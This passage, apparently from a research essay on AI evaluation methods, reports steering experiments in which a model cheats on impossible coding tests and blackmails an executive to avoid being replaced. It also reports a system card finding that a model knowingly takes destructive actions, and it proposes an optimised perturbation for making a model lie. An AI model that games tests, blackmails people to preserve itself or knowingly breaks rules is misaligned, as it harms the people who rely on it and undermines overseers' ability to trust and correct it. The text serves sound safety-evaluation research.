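Rule-following looks easier to score than honesty, because an evaluator can check whether an agent cheated on a test or deleted a file. The most striking results come from vectors built without examples of rule-breaking. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters feeling that emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They stress that these vectors don't show that the model feels anything.

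They then gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. One task was to add up 100,000 numbers faster than ordinary code can. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so code that inferred this from a few entries could use a formula and pass, but it would give wrong sums on other lists. The table shows how often the model cheated on these tasks and how often it used blackmail in a separate scenario, where it learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. A positive strength pushes the activations towards the emotion, and a strength of 0.05 means the push is 5% as long as the average activation.

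| Test | Emotion | Pushed away | Unsteered | Pushed towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven impossible tasks, strength 0.1 | Desperate | About 5% | not given here | About 70% |
| Seven impossible tasks, strength 0.1 | Calm | About 65% | not given here | About 10% |
| Summing task, strength 0.05 | Desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Blackmail, strength 0.05 | Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail, strength 0.05 | Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

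These pushes are small. At one layer, a push at right angles to an activation and 0.05 times its length turns it by about 3 degrees. The random vectors that Korznikov and colleagues used to break refusal were 15 to 40 times as long relative to the activations. The small pushes used vectors built from stories, which couldn't have picked up cheating from examples of it, so the model seems to have already linked desperation with cutting corners. This is better evidence of an existing tendency than results from a vector built from transcripts of cheating would be.

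Sofroniew and colleagues also found evidence that ordinary prompts move the model along this direction. While the unsteered model worked on the summing task, its activations moved further towards "desperate" each time the tests failed, and moved back after it found a cheat that passed. They also ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each, and "desperate" activity was higher on the versions that led to more blackmail. This answers part of the sceptics' objection, but fully answering it would require showing that prompts move the activations about as far as the steering did.

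It is hard to guess from an emotion's name whether steering towards it will increase or reduce blackmail. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced it. Steering away from "nervous" increased it, and the model then justified itself confidently, with few moral reservations. With "angry", the rate of blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and fell at higher strengths. At 0.1, the model was so angry in tone that it told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Steering strongly away from "calm" often had the same result. An evaluator who counted only blackmail would have mistaken the most extreme behaviour in the experiment for an improvement.

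She therefore has to test both positive and negative steering at a range of strengths, and grade everything the model does instead of looking for one kind of misconduct. She also can't expect to see the cause in the transcript. In the summing task, the model steered towards "desperate" cheated without any visible sign of desperation.

An agent may break a rule knowingly or because it misunderstood the rule, just as a false statement may be a lie or an error. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analyses of the model's internals indicated that the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. If that is right, explaining the rules better won't fix this behavior.

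A latent attack on rule-following also requires a check that the model still understands the rule. Suppose an agent is told not to touch a company's live database, but deletes a table under perturbation. The evaluator can ask it, with the same perturbation in place, whether the instructions allow deletions. If it says no, it broke a rule it understood. If it says yes, the perturbation may have changed how it reads the instructions, so the deletion is little evidence that it is willing to break them.

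### An optimised attack on honesty

None of these experiments optimised a perturbation to make a model lie within a stated budget. Wang and colleagues came closest, with a ready-made direction and a strength chosen because it worked. An optimised version would have to stop the search from succeeding through errors, which the usual loss doesn't do. For *N* questions, the evaluator could minimise

*L*(δ) = −(1/*N*) Σ [log *P*(false statement | pressured prompt *i*, δ) + λ log *P*(true answer | neutral prompt *i*, δ)]

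subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The first term rewards a false statement under pressure. The second rewards the model for still giving the true answer when nobody is pressing it, and λ sets how much that counts.

She would run the search twice, with λ at 0 and at 1, raise the perturbation size ε until each version succeeds, and check both on new questions. Success at λ = 0 means only that the perturbed model states falsehoods. At λ = 1 it must also keep its beliefs, so the smallest successful perturbation can't be smaller than at λ = 0, provided both searches find the true minimum. If the sizes are 6 and 14 units, the model starts making errors at 6 but doesn't start lying until 14, so a test that counted false statements would make its honesty look less than half as robust as it is.

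The optimiser could still find a perturbation that makes the model contradict the record whenever the manager appears in the prompt, regardless of what the manager wants to hear. To catch this, half of the records should contain news the manager wants to hear. A model that tends to please the manager would report those correctly and misreport only the unwelcome ones. If the model also tells a manager who is hoping for a pass that a working pump has failed, the perturbation has merely reversed its answers.

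The evaluator should run the same searches on a model trained to lie only under pressure and, for comparison, add random vectors of the same size as the successful push. She should sort all the results into the four rows of the table and check beliefs with indirect tasks such as the repair list. For rule-following, she can use the same design but replace the neutral question about the record with one about what the instructions allow.
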